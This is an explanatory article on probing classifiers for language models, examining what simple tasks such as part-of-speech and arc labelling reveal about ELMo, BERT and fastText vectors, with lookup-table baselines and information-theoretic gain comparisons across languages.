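# Part-of-speech and other simple probing tasks: what they can and cannot show about language models

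## What a probe is and what the simple tasks ask of it

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal numbers contain. A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking at it. To test whether the vectors contain information about the difference between nouns and verbs, a researcher takes sentences in which linguists have already marked the nouns and verbs, runs them through the model, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the marks from the vectors. If the probe also does well on sentences it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the vectors contain this information. Since about 2018, researchers have argued over how much such a result shows when the property is as simple as part of speech.

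Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies of word vectors from 2015. The name comes from work on images by Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compared their classifiers to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without changing it. The method remains standard on much larger models. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists it among the basic tools for interpreting large language models, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a linear probe on OLMo 3, an open model, to recover which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into the model's internal state. Most of the argument about simple tasks, though, concerned ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, three models from 2018 and 2019.

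### From a sentence to vectors

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes ELMo, which is built from two language models. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts each word from the words after it. ELMo joins the two models' internal states at a given word to form that word's vector. It has three layers of such vectors. The bottom layer depends only on the word's spelling, while the upper two depend on the whole sentence.

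Later the same year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model BERT, which works on word pieces. Its vocabulary has 30,000 pieces, with common words kept whole and rarer ones split into fragments. Each piece starts as a vector from a table and passes through 12 layers (24 in the larger version), each of which mixes in information from the pieces on both sides. The result is a vector of 768 numbers per piece (1,024 in the larger version). Training picks 15% of the pieces at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the surrounding text. It uses no part-of-speech labels. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT had been trained too little and introduced RoBERTa, which is BERT with a better training recipe. Because linguists label whole words, experimenters commonly average the vectors of a word's pieces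 to get one vector per word.

Linguists distinguish word tokens from word types. "The dog saw the cat" contains five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Older methods such as GloVe and fastText, which learn from how words occur together in large bodies of text, produce one vector per type, so "the" has the same vector in every sentence. The simplest type vector is the one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 marking the word and zeros everywhere else. It encodes only the word's identity. ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa produce contextual vectors, which are computed for each token from the sentence it appears in.

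Peters and colleagues illustrate the gain with the word "play". The nearest neighbours of its GloVe vector include both verbs and nouns, and tend to relate to sport: "playing", "game", "played", "players", "football". ELMo gives "play" a different vector in each sentence. The closest match they found for a sentence about a spectacular baseball play was another sentence about good play on the field, and the closest match for one about a Broadway play was a sentence about actors and their roles.

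A contextual vector still encodes the word's identity, along with some information about the surrounding words, and a probe can use either. Most of the problems with simple probing tasks arise from this.

### Training a probe on a frozen model

The procedure has few steps. The researcher runs the labelled sentences through the model, stores the vectors, and from then on leaves the model alone, which is what "frozen" means. The simplest probe computes

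softmax(*W h* + *b*)

where *h* is the stored vector, *W* a table of weights with one row per label, and *b* one extra number per label. Multiplying *h* by *W* and adding *b* yields a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only *W* and *b*, so as to raise the probability of the correct label. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of that probability: a probe that gives the right answer a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and at nine tenths it pays about 0.15. With 16 parts of speech and BERT's 768 numbers, such a probe has 12,304 numbers to learn, against 110 million in the model underneath. Many probes are somewhat bigger, with one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores.

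Freezing the model matters because it might otherwise learn parts of speech while the probe is trained, and a good score would then be little evidence of what its vectors contained before.

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Common comparisons are with a system built for the task, a probe on word-type vectors, or a probe on an untrained encoder, which has the model's architecture but random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used an untrained encoder to isolate the effect of training. They trained part-of-speech probes on the output of an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network inside ELMo, with its weights left at their random starting values. Because the architecture is the same, any lead the trained network has over the random one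 should come from training.

With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the network with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best trained language model. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained model and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights scramble a sentence but preserve its information, so a probe with enough examples can identify nearby words and memorise the tags that go with them. To check, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the random network beat all the trained ones. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which gave it plenty of room to memorise, but the result still shows that a network that has learned nothing about language can produce a respectable part-of-speech score. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar with images of handwritten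 digits, where passing the picture through random layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Three tasks on one short sentence

The labels for these experiments come from treebanks, collections of sentences that people have annotated with grammatical structure. Many studies use Universal Dependencies, a community project that applies one annotation scheme across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) describes treebanks for 90 languages. The scheme gives each word a part of speech. It also links every word except the sentence's root to a head, the word it depends on, and labels the relation.

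Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use two sentences that show what is at stake, "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Their annotation looks like this:

| Sentence | Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love is blind | love | noun | blind | subject |
| | is | auxiliary | blind | copula |
| | blind | adjective | (root) | |
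| greed can blind love | greed | noun | blind | subject |
| | can | auxiliary | blind | auxiliary |
| | blind | verb | (root) | |
| | love | noun | blind | object |

In the first tree, the adjective heads the clause instead of the linking "is", following the Universal Dependencies guidelines. This may puzzle readers who learned at school that the verb holds the sentence together.

*Part-of-speech labelling* means predicting a word's class from its vector alone. For example, the correct label for "blind" may be "adjective" in one sentence and "verb" in another. A word-type vector for "blind" is the same in both sentences, so a probe that uses it must predict the same label both times and get at least one wrong.

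*Arc labelling* means naming the relation between two words already known to be linked. The probe receives the vectors of "love" and "blind", usually joined end to end, and predicts "subject" or "object". In both sentences "love" is a noun and "blind" is its head, so word-type vectors give the probe the same input each time, even though the correct label differs.

*Dependency parsing* means finding the head of every word, and thus the whole tree, without being told, for example, that "love" goes with "blind". A sentence of *n* words has *n* to the power *n* − 1 possible trees with a single root, which is 9 for "love is blind", 64 for "greed can blind love" and more than 10^24 for a sentence of twenty words. Some studies use tasks in between. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) had probes decide whether two given words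 are linked, using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had probes pick a head for each word separately, without requiring that the choices form a tree.

Both labelling tasks are simplified versions of long-standing language-engineering tasks. A full part-of-speech tagger can treat a sentence's tags as a sequence, so tagging "can" as an auxiliary makes a verb more likely next. A part-of-speech probe labels each word without using the tags given to the others. A parser has to build a consistent tree, in which every word except the root has exactly one head and the links don't form a loop, whereas an arc-labelling probe is given the correct tree and only labels the links. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) casts eight linguistic tasks into this labelling form and states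 that its scores are therefore not comparable with those of systems that do the whole job.

### Why researchers chose easy tasks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, used simple tasks because it is hard to learn what a vector contains from how well it serves in a demanding application. When a system correctly decides that a sentence from a film review expresses an opinion, it is hard to tell what the decision was based on. Demanding tasks can also have unintended shortcuts. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, looking for negation words already gave good accuracy. A question such as "what tense is the main verb in?" leaves less to interpret, and its designers can control for hidden cues more easily. It also works with any model that produces a vector.

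Restricting a probe to one or two vectors also helps show where its information about context comes from. Tenney and colleagues built their probe so that it could learn about the rest of the sentence only through the vectors of the words in question. If a probe that receives only the vector for "blind" can distinguish the adjective from the verb, the model must have added information about the neighbouring words to that vector. A probe that received the whole sentence and could combine information across words could have worked out the answer itself.

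Easy tasks also allow small probes, which researchers wanted because a large probe might learn the task from the labelled examples regardless of what the vectors contained. Hewitt and Liang say this worry is why probes are given only one or two vectors. Peters and colleagues considered a linear classifier a direct test of ELMo's vectors because it adds so little of its own. Probing became popular through results like theirs, in which the classifier labelled 97.3% of words in *Wall Street Journal* text correctly, compared with 97.8% for the best purpose-built tagger in their comparison.

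Many later papers cite Alain and Bengio for the linear probe. The last layer of a network that sorts images has to produce features from which a linear function can read off the answer, so it makes sense to measure how close each earlier layer comes to that. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the score depends less on luck or skill in training. The convexity argument applies equally well to language. The argument about layers applies less well, because Alain and Bengio probed their networks for the same classes the networks had been trained on. BERT is trained to make the hidden word easy to read off from its last layer, but it isn't trained to do the same for parts of speech. If a linear probe did badly on them, the vectors might only be storing them in some other form. Researchers later disagreed about how to limit a probe without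 distorting the result.

These arguments don't guarantee that a probe needs context to do well. Sentences like the two about love show that context can decide the label, but not how often it does. Most words nearly always belong to the same class, and a lookup table that gives each word, or each pair of words, its most frequent label gets most answers right in both labelling tasks. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative probing task. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same year, went further and argued that "toy" tasks hide how much syntax contextual vectors carry.

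Easy probing tasks face two separate criticisms, which call for different evidence. First, a high score may show nothing about the model, because the identity of the word could account for it. Second, an easy task may understate what a model knows, because contextual vectors have so little room to improve on word-type vectors that a real difference between them hardly shows.

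## What a lookup table already gets right

Both criticisms start from the observation that a system can do well on these tasks without using the sentence. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measured how well such a system can do, using a lookup table for each of the two labelling tasks. The tables use only counts from the training data, with no vectors or neural network.

### Looking up a word, or a pair of words

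The table for part-of-speech labelling follows two rules:

1. If the word occurs in the training data, give it the label it most often has there.
2. If it doesn't, give it the most frequent label in the whole training set.

Suppose nouns are the most common class in some training set, and that the set includes these words, with invented counts:

| Word | Labels in the training data | Label from the table |
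|---|---|---|
| the | determiner 600 | determiner |
| can | auxiliary 95, noun 5 | auxiliary |
| love | verb 30, noun 20 | verb |
| dogs | noun 12 | noun |

Suppose the test sentences are "dogs can love the postman" and "love can frighten the dogs", and "postman" and "frighten" never occur in training. The table tags all five words of the first sentence correctly, including "postman", which it labels a noun by default. In the second sentence, it mistakes the noun "love" for a verb and the verb "frighten" for a noun, so it tags eight of the ten words correctly overall.

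The two mistakes have different causes. A larger training set would probably contain "frighten", and the table would then get it right. No amount of data would fix the mistake on "love", because the correct answer depends on the sentence.

A lookup table can do well even in a language full of ambiguous words, because those words usually appear in their more common class. In the counts above, "can" and "love" each have two labels and together account for 150 of the 762 tokens, or about 20%. Yet always choosing the more common label is wrong for only 25 tokens, or about 3% of the total.

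For arc labelling, where the input is a word and its head, the table needs four rules:

1. If the pair occurs in the training data, give it the label it most often has there.
2. If the pair is new but the dependent word is known, give the dependent's most frequent label.
3. If the dependent is new but the head is known, give the head's most frequent label.
4. If both are new, give the most frequent label overall.

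"Dogs can love the postman" has four arcs. If "can" has depended on "love" before, the first rule correctly gives "auxiliary". "The" with "postman" is a new pair, but "the" is nearly always a determiner, so the second rule gets it right. If "dogs" is usually the object of "love" in the training data, the first rule gives "object", although "dogs" is the subject here. The table doesn't record word order, so "dogs love" and "love dogs" are the same entry. "Postman" is new, so its label comes from the third rule, which wrongly gives "subject" if most words that depend on "love" are subjects. The table would then get only two of the four relations right, although it got every part of speech right in the same sentence.

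### The scores in five languages

Pimentel and colleagues ran both tables on five languages from Universal Dependencies. The training sizes below come from their other 2020 paper, which uses the same release of the treebanks.

| Language | Words in training data | Part of speech | Arc labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 86% | 68% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 87% | 63% |
| Basque | 72,869 | 86% | 67% |
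| Turkish | 37,769 | 83% | 58% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 72% | 62% |

The table labels more than 80% of words with the right part of speech in four of the five languages. The exception is Marathi, at 72%. Its training set has only about 3,000 words, so many test words must be new to the table, which gives them all the same default label. Pimentel and colleagues don't report how many errors come from unseen words, but the low score probably has more to do with the size of the treebank than with Marathi itself. The score is also imprecise because the test set has only 412 words. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, if the words are treated as independent draws.

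Training size explains the arc scores less well. Turkish has about thirteen times as many training arcs as Marathi but a lower score. The difference in scores could be chance, since Marathi has only 365 test arcs. Word identity clearly predicts relations far less accurately than it predicts parts of speech, by 18 points in English and 25 in Turkish.

### How much is left for context

A probe that reads contextual vectors can beat the lookup table by at most the task's headroom, which is the difference between the table's score and the best attainable score. The best attainable score is below 100% because the reference labels contain mistakes and judgement calls. A probe that gives the right label where an annotator made a mistake is marked wrong.

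Long before anyone probed a neural network, researchers building part-of-speech taggers found that a lookup table works well. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, describe a 1971 tagger that relied on rules about which tags can follow each other and got only 77% of words right. That made tagging look hard until 1993, when Eugene Charniak and colleagues reported that a table that gives each word its most common tag got 90%. Manning and Schütze explain that most words are used mainly as one part of speech. English speakers can "flour" a pan, for example, but "flour" is nearly always a noun. Later work on tagging adopted the 90% table as its baseline. The best system in the 1993 paper, *Equations for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, also used context and reached 96.45% on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, with 181 tags.

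More recent figures leave even less room for improvement. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the most-frequent-tag baseline at about 92% on *Wall Street Journal* text and human performance at about 97%, a gap of about 5 points. The baseline is this accurate even though many words are ambiguous. Only 14% of the word types in their *Wall Street Journal* data have more than one tag, but those types make up 55% of the running words. "Back" can take six different tags, in phrases such as "a back seat", "in the back" and "back the bill".

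The 97% is not a hard limit, since the linear probe on ELMo and the purpose-built tagger that Peters and colleagues compared it with both scored slightly higher on text from the same newspaper. One likely reason is that a system trained on a treebank can learn the annotators' habits, including their consistent mistakes, and so agree with them more often than another person would. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put the upper bound at about 98%, which would leave 6 points of headroom.

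Context can't account for all of that gap, because some of the table's errors are on words it has never seen. According to the same slides, choosing the most common tag gets 90.3% accuracy with a bad method for unknown words and 93.7% with a good one. Such methods can work from the form of the word alone, without using the rest of the sentence. Manning and Schütze describe one that uses capital letters, hyphens and endings such as "-ing". It cut the error rate on unknown words from more than 40% to less than 20%. The 93.7% result is only 3.3 points below the human figure and 4.3 below the slides' upper bound.

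The same calculation is rougher for the Universal Dependencies treebanks. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which taggers exceeded 97% across 15 of the project's languages. If 97% is the ceiling in every language, the lookup table falls short on part of speech by 11 points in English and Basque, 10 in Finnish, 14 in Turkish and 25 in Marathi. These gaps overstate how much context could add, because Pimentel and colleagues' table handles unseen words about as crudely as possible. Even a word-type vector can do better. fastText builds its vectors partly from fragments of words, so a probe on fastText can use an ending that appeared on other words. The lookup scores don't show how much of the 11-point gap in English is due to spelling and how much to context. In Marathi, spelling and lack of data may well account for most of the 25 points.

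For arc labelling there is no similar estimate of the ceiling. The table scores 32 to 42 points below perfect, and that gap is also larger than context could close. When a pair is new but the dependent is known, the table ignores the head. But a probe on two word-type vectors can use both words and treat a new pair like similar pairs from the training data.

### The critique as an argument

Pimentel and colleagues use the lookup scores to support their claim that easy tasks hide syntax. The argument runs roughly like this:

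1. A lookup table, which uses only the identity of the words, scores high on the task.
2. So little of the score depends on context.
3. Contextual and word-type vectors both carry the identity of the word, so probes on either will get the easy cases right and their scores will be close.
4. Contextual vectors encode much more syntax than word-type vectors do.
5. So the task hides much of what the model encodes.

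The first premise is well supported for part-of-speech labelling, though less so in Marathi, but it is doubtful for arc labelling. A score of 58% is high for such a crude method, but it still leaves many arcs mislabelled. Pimentel and colleagues describe the lookup accuracies as relatively high only for parts of speech. Their conclusion covers both tasks, so for arc labelling they need different evidence, which is how well probes on word-type vectors perform.

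The second premise follows from the first only if we know the ceiling and what the lookup table gets wrong. We know both well enough for newspaper English, where the second premise holds and the table falls perhaps 3 to 6 points below the ceiling. On the English web text in Universal Dependencies, the gap is about twice as large, and an unknown part of it comes from unseen words. The second premise may be false for arc labels.

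The third premise is mostly right. Jurafsky and Martin report that taggers on English treebanks reach about 97% whatever the algorithm, and that BERT does about as well as hidden Markov models, a method from the 1980s and 1990s that combines each word's usual tags with the tags that tend to follow one another. A measure that gives almost the same score to BERT and to such an old method is a poor way of telling models apart. But small differences can still be detectable. The English test set has 24,958 words, enough to measure a score near 95% to within about 0.3 points, so a real difference of one point would show up, though in Marathi the same difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

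The third premise also tacitly assumes that the probe can read the word's identity from a contextual vector as easily as from a word-type vector. A one-hot vector encodes only the identity, but in BERT's vector the probe has to separate it from other information. A probe that fails to do this may score lower with BERT's vector, even though it contains more information than the one-hot vector.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which no lookup score can support. Suppose a language model had learned nothing about syntax beyond each word's usual class. The table would still get 86% on English, and the probe on this model would still score close to the probe on word-type vectors. The same would happen if the model had learned a great deal of syntax that the task doesn't require. High lookup scores are therefore evidence that the task separates models poorly, not that a large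 difference exists.

Pimentel and colleagues have two other reasons to believe that the models differ in ways the easier tasks don't show. The first is that BERT and ELMo became famous by raising scores on difficult tasks such as answering questions, yet they gain little on probing tasks. That contrast would be strange if the models had learned nothing new. This is suggestive, but a model can get better at answering questions because it encodes more about word meanings or the world, without representing grammar any better. The second reason, a wide gap between BERT and fastText on dependency parsing, bears directly on syntax. The claim of a hidden difference therefore depends on the parsing experiments, and the lookup table only helps to explain why the easier tasks didn't show the same gap.

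### What the last few points are worth

A defender of part-of-speech probes can accept nearly all of this and still reply that the remaining points are the ones that matter. The table already handles the words that need no context. The cases it misses include "love" as a noun and "can" as a container, where a contextual vector should help. A gain of only 2 points on *Wall Street Journal* text is two-fifths of the 5 points the table left to gain.

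A difference of a few points in per-word accuracy makes a larger difference in how many whole sentences are tagged correctly. Manning and Schütze point out that newspaper sentences average more than twenty words, so even a tagger with 96% accuracy makes about one mistake per sentence. If errors were independent, a lookup table with 92% accuracy would tag every word correctly in about 19% of twenty-word sentences, and a tagger with 97% accuracy would do so in about 54%.

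A small difference in average accuracy can conceal a large difference on ambiguous words. In *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, Elkahky, Webster and colleagues (2018) collected more than 30,000 naturally occurring examples in which it isn't trivial to tell whether a word is a noun or a verb. Taggers whose accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* was within 1 percentage point of each other ranged from 57% to 75% on these examples. If such cases made up 5% of ordinary text, a difference of 18 points on them would change overall accuracy by only 0.9 points.

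Elkahky and colleagues then added contextual vectors and targeted training data to the strongest tagger, which raised its accuracy from 75% to 89%. Because they combined the two changes, the 14-point improvement doesn't show how much the contextual vectors contributed by themselves. They also used the improved tagger to help a text-to-speech system choose between words that are spelled alike but pronounced differently, and the system made 28% fewer errors than the best earlier learned model. The distinction therefore has practical value, even though it barely affects the usual average accuracy.

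Some of the last few points of accuracy are surely lost to disputed labels, which no amount of context would resolve, but a tagger near the supposed ceiling can still make plain mistakes. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (2024) presents sentences that at least one of four standard taggers got wrong, and reports that the taggers often failed on rather straightforward cases. The sentences were chosen because machines found them difficult, so they can't show how common such failures are in ordinary text.

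The reply is therefore a better defense of the part-of-speech label than of the usual part-of-speech score, because an average over all words gives most of its weight to words like "the" and "dogs", which the table already labels correctly. If the interesting words are the ones the table gets wrong, an experimenter can score those separately or remove the easy ones from the test, as some later studies did. Otherwise, a reader who sees two probes at 95% and 96% can't tell whether the second model uses context better or is only better at guessing the class of a rare word from its spelling.

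## Comparing contextual vectors with word-type vectors

To separate spelling from context, a researcher can train two probes on the same labels, one on contextual vectors and one on word-type vectors. The word-type probe can use a word's spelling but not the rest of its sentence. If the contextual probe does better, its advantage should come from the rest of the sentence, but this inference depends heavily on both probes making equally good use of their vectors.

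In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues compared contextual vectors with word-type vectors in eleven languages, on part-of-speech labelling and arc labelling. The contextual vectors came from multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages. The word-type vectors were one-hot vectors and fastText vectors, the latter made separately for each language.

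### What fastText adds to a lookup table

A probe on one-hot vectors is close to a lookup table, since its predictions for words that weren't in its training data are only guesses. In English, the probe labels the part of speech correctly for 85% of words, compared with 86% for the lookup table.

fastText has a head start because it learns from unlabelled text before the probe sees any labels. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, proposed building each word's vector from the vectors of its character sequences. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with the word "where". fastText marks the beginning and end of the word, which gives `<where>`, and takes every run of three to six characters. The runs of three are `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. With the longer runs and the whole word there are 15 pieces,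 and the vector for "where" is the sum of theirs. Training adjusts the pieces so that each word's vector helps to predict the words that appear near it.

This helps with words that are missing from the treebank, such as "frighten" in the earlier lookup example. "Frighten" shares the piece `ghten>` with "brighten" and "tighten", so a probe trained with those labelled as verbs can make a better guess than "noun". fastText's training text probably also includes "frighten" itself, in positions where verbs occur. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) describes fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and on web pages drawn from a crawl of about 24 terabytes of raw text. The English treebank is tiny in comparison, though Pimentel and colleagues don't specify which fastText vectors they used.

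The advantage should be greatest in languages that express much of their grammar through word endings, and *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) names Finnish and Turkish as examples. The part-of-speech scores fit this:

| Language | Lookup table | fastText | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Basque | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| Finnish | 87% | 96% | 95% |
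| Turkish | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| Marathi | 72% | 79% | 83% |

In English, fastText accounts for 4 of the 9 points between the lookup table and BERT, and the other 5 may be due to context. In Turkish, spelling and pretraining account for 12 points, and BERT adds nothing further.

fastText is not innocent of context, though, because its vector for "love" reflects thousands of sentences with "love" in them. A small difference between BERT and fastText therefore doesn't imply that BERT learned little grammar from its training text. BERT may have learned a lot of grammar that applies to a word wherever it occurs, and fastText may have learned much of the same.

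### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's top prediction was right. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to measure information, so they also took the probe's confidence into account.

They start from the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain the label of a word is before anyone looks at the word:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of words with label t. Sixteen equally common labels would have an entropy of 4 bits. English parts of speech are not equally common, so they are a little easier to guess, and their entropy is 3.61 bits.

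The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about the label T that remains once the vector R is known. Computing it exactly would require the true probability of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. We can estimate it by training a probe and averaging the usual penalty, in bits, over the test words. An imperfect probe's penalty is on average higher than the true conditional entropy, so the estimate tends to be too high, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value.

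For this reason they used the best probe they could find instead of a simple one. For each language, task and type of vector, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings, such as the number and size of the layers. They kept the network with the lowest penalty on a validation set and measured its penalty on the test set.

The gain is the difference between two conditional entropies:

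gain = H(T | word-type vector) − H(T | contextual vector)

In English, the best part-of-speech probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and the best one on BERT left 0.23. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the 3.61 bits of label entropy.

### The results in eleven languages

Each gain below is a percentage of the label entropy for that language and task. A negative number means that the BERT probe did worse than the probe on word-type vectors.

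| Language | Part of speech: gain over fastText | Part of speech: gain over one-hot | Arc labels: gain over fastText | Arc labels: gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 8.8 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| English | 4.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| Marathi | 4.4 | 23.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 13.1 |
| Telugu | −0.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 |
| Indonesian | −0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
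| Basque | −2.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 19.0 |
| Finnish | −2.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 26.0 |
| Tamil | −3.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 | 33.7 |
| Turkish | −4.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 | 22.4 |

For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in five languages and worse in six, although Telugu was practically a tie. For arc labels, BERT did better in all eleven, by 1.2% to 12.2%. Because of these results, Pimentel and colleagues called part-of-speech labelling uninformative. They added that even on arc labels, multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline.

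BERT's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. In Tamil, its part-of-speech gain over one-hot vectors is the largest of any language, but its result against fastText is nearly the worst. The Tamil treebank has only 6,329 training words, so many test words are new to a probe trained on one-hot vectors, and any vector with some information about spelling or meaning will easily beat it. Most of the gain over one-hot vectors therefore can't be credited to context.

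Korean also relies heavily on endings, yet fastText gets only 85% of its parts of speech right, against 92% for BERT. This may be because each Korean character stands for a whole syllable, so a one-syllable ending plus the end-of-word mark is only two characters long, too short to be a fastText piece of its own.

### Why a gain can come out negative

The true gain can't be negative, so Pimentel and colleagues reject the literal interpretation of the Turkish result, that reading the sentence destroys information about parts of speech.

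Their argument assumes that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different words or sentences, which is very plausible for lists of 768 numbers. In that case a BERT vector identifies the word it belongs to. In principle, a program could work out from the vector that the word is "love" and fetch the fastText vector for "love". Whatever a probe can predict from fastText, it could then also predict from BERT by this detour. The general principle is the data-processing inequality: processing a signal can lose information about something else but can't add any. (They use the same principle for a more sweeping theorem about what contextual vectors can contain.)

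The negative numbers arise because each conditional entropy is only an estimate, and each estimate is too high by however much its probe falls short of a perfect one:

estimated gain = true gain + shortfall of the fastText probe − shortfall of the BERT probe

In Turkish the estimated gain is 0.23 − 0.36 = −0.13 bits. Since the true gain cannot be negative, the BERT probe must overestimate the remaining uncertainty by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe does, apart from chance variation in the test sample. So more than a third of the 0.36 bits estimated for BERT comes from the probe rather than the vector.

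Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data, because the BERT probe has to learn from it to recover a word's identity. In line with this explanation, the three largest treebanks, Czech, Korean and English, all show positive gains. But Finnish, the fourth largest, shows no gain, and Marathi, the smallest, shows a gain, although its tiny test set makes that result imprecise.

Two features of the design may also have put BERT at a disadvantage. The experiment compared a single multilingual model with fastText vectors tailored to each language. It also used BERT's output vectors, which are not its best for predicting part of speech. When Liu and colleagues probed every layer of an English BERT of the same depth, part-of-speech accuracy on web text peaked at 95.2% in layer 8 and fell to 93.9% in layer 12, the last.

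The same errors can also make a gain too large. Context can't remove more uncertainty than the word's identity leaves. Counting labels in the Korean treebank suggests that a word's identity leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech, yet the estimated gain over fastText is 0.27 bits. The count underestimates the uncertainty, because a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous. Still, some of Korean's gain is probably due to a failure of the fastText probe. For Turkish the same count gives 0.08 bits, which suggests that even a perfect contextual vector could have added little.

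The six negative gains show that 50 attempts at training a probe failed to reveal any extra information about parts of speech in BERT's vectors, but this is poor evidence that the vectors contain none. A later method, conditional probing, reduces the problem by giving the probe the contextual and word-type vectors together.

### A small share of a large total

The percentages also look small because they are shares of the total uncertainty, including the part that fastText removes. In English, a fastText vector removes 89% of the uncertainty about part of speech, so a contextual vector could gain at most 11%. BERT gains 4.4%, about two-fifths of that maximum. For English arc labels, the total is 4.48 bits, of which fastText leaves 1.00 unexplained and BERT leaves 0.45. BERT's gain is 12.2% of the total but more than half of what fastText left unexplained.

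Accuracy gives a similar impression. On English arc labels, BERT scores 91% and fastText 78%. This 13-point difference is evidence against the claim that arc labelling hides the advantage of contextual vectors, at least in English. The claim is more plausible in Turkish, where BERT scores 77% and fastText 75%.

### Which tasks gain most from context

Tenney and colleagues' comparison is less likely to show a spurious loss for contextual vectors. Their word-type vectors came from the bottom layer of each model, before the model mixes in any context. Their contextual probe received a weighted mix of all the layers, including the bottom one, so it had the word-type information in the same form as the word-type probe did.

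They scored the probes with F1, a number out of 100 that is lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. The table gives their results for the 24-layer version of BERT. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives the share of the baseline's error that context removed, where error is 100 minus F1.

| Task | Word-type vectors | Contextual vectors | Difference | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
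| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 | 67% |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Arc labels | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Type of named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |

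Part of speech ranks near the bottom by points gained but second by share of errors removed. Tenney and colleagues noticed the same pattern with ELMo, which gained only 6.3 points on parts of speech but removed 66% of the errors. They attributed the small gain to how well the word alone predicts its label, and took the large reduction in errors as a sign that ELMo does encode part-of-speech information. In English, then, contextual vectors correct most of the errors made when predicting from the word alone.

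Context helped least where a task depended on a finer understanding of the situation. When the task was to identify properties of the participants in an event, such as whether someone was aware of what was happening, ELMo's context added between 1 and 5 points. On pronouns that only common sense can resolve, ELMo did no better than its baseline, and the larger BERT reached only 61.4.

A large gain doesn't prove that a model has analysed the sentence. Relations had the largest gain in the table, but many of them can be guessed from a single word, such as "caused". When Tenney and colleagues also gave the baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo on that task. In another test, they gave the baseline one neighbouring word on each side, which closed 72% of the gap on average across the tasks. Two words on each side closed 79% and were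 enough to match ELMo on types of phrase. ELMo's advantage was clearer over longer distances. Its score for arc labels fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight positions further apart, while the scores of baselines limited to nearby words fell quickly.

Liu and colleagues covered more tasks with linear probes, using GloVe vectors as the baseline. The best layer of the 24-layer BERT beat GloVe by 6 points on parts of speech in newspaper text and by 12 on web text. The lead was 21 points for arc labels on web text and 31 for dividing a sentence into short phrases. It reached 39 points for the meaning of prepositions, such as whether "for" marks a duration, as in "booked for 2 nights". A preposition's spelling gives almost no clue to which of its meanings applies.

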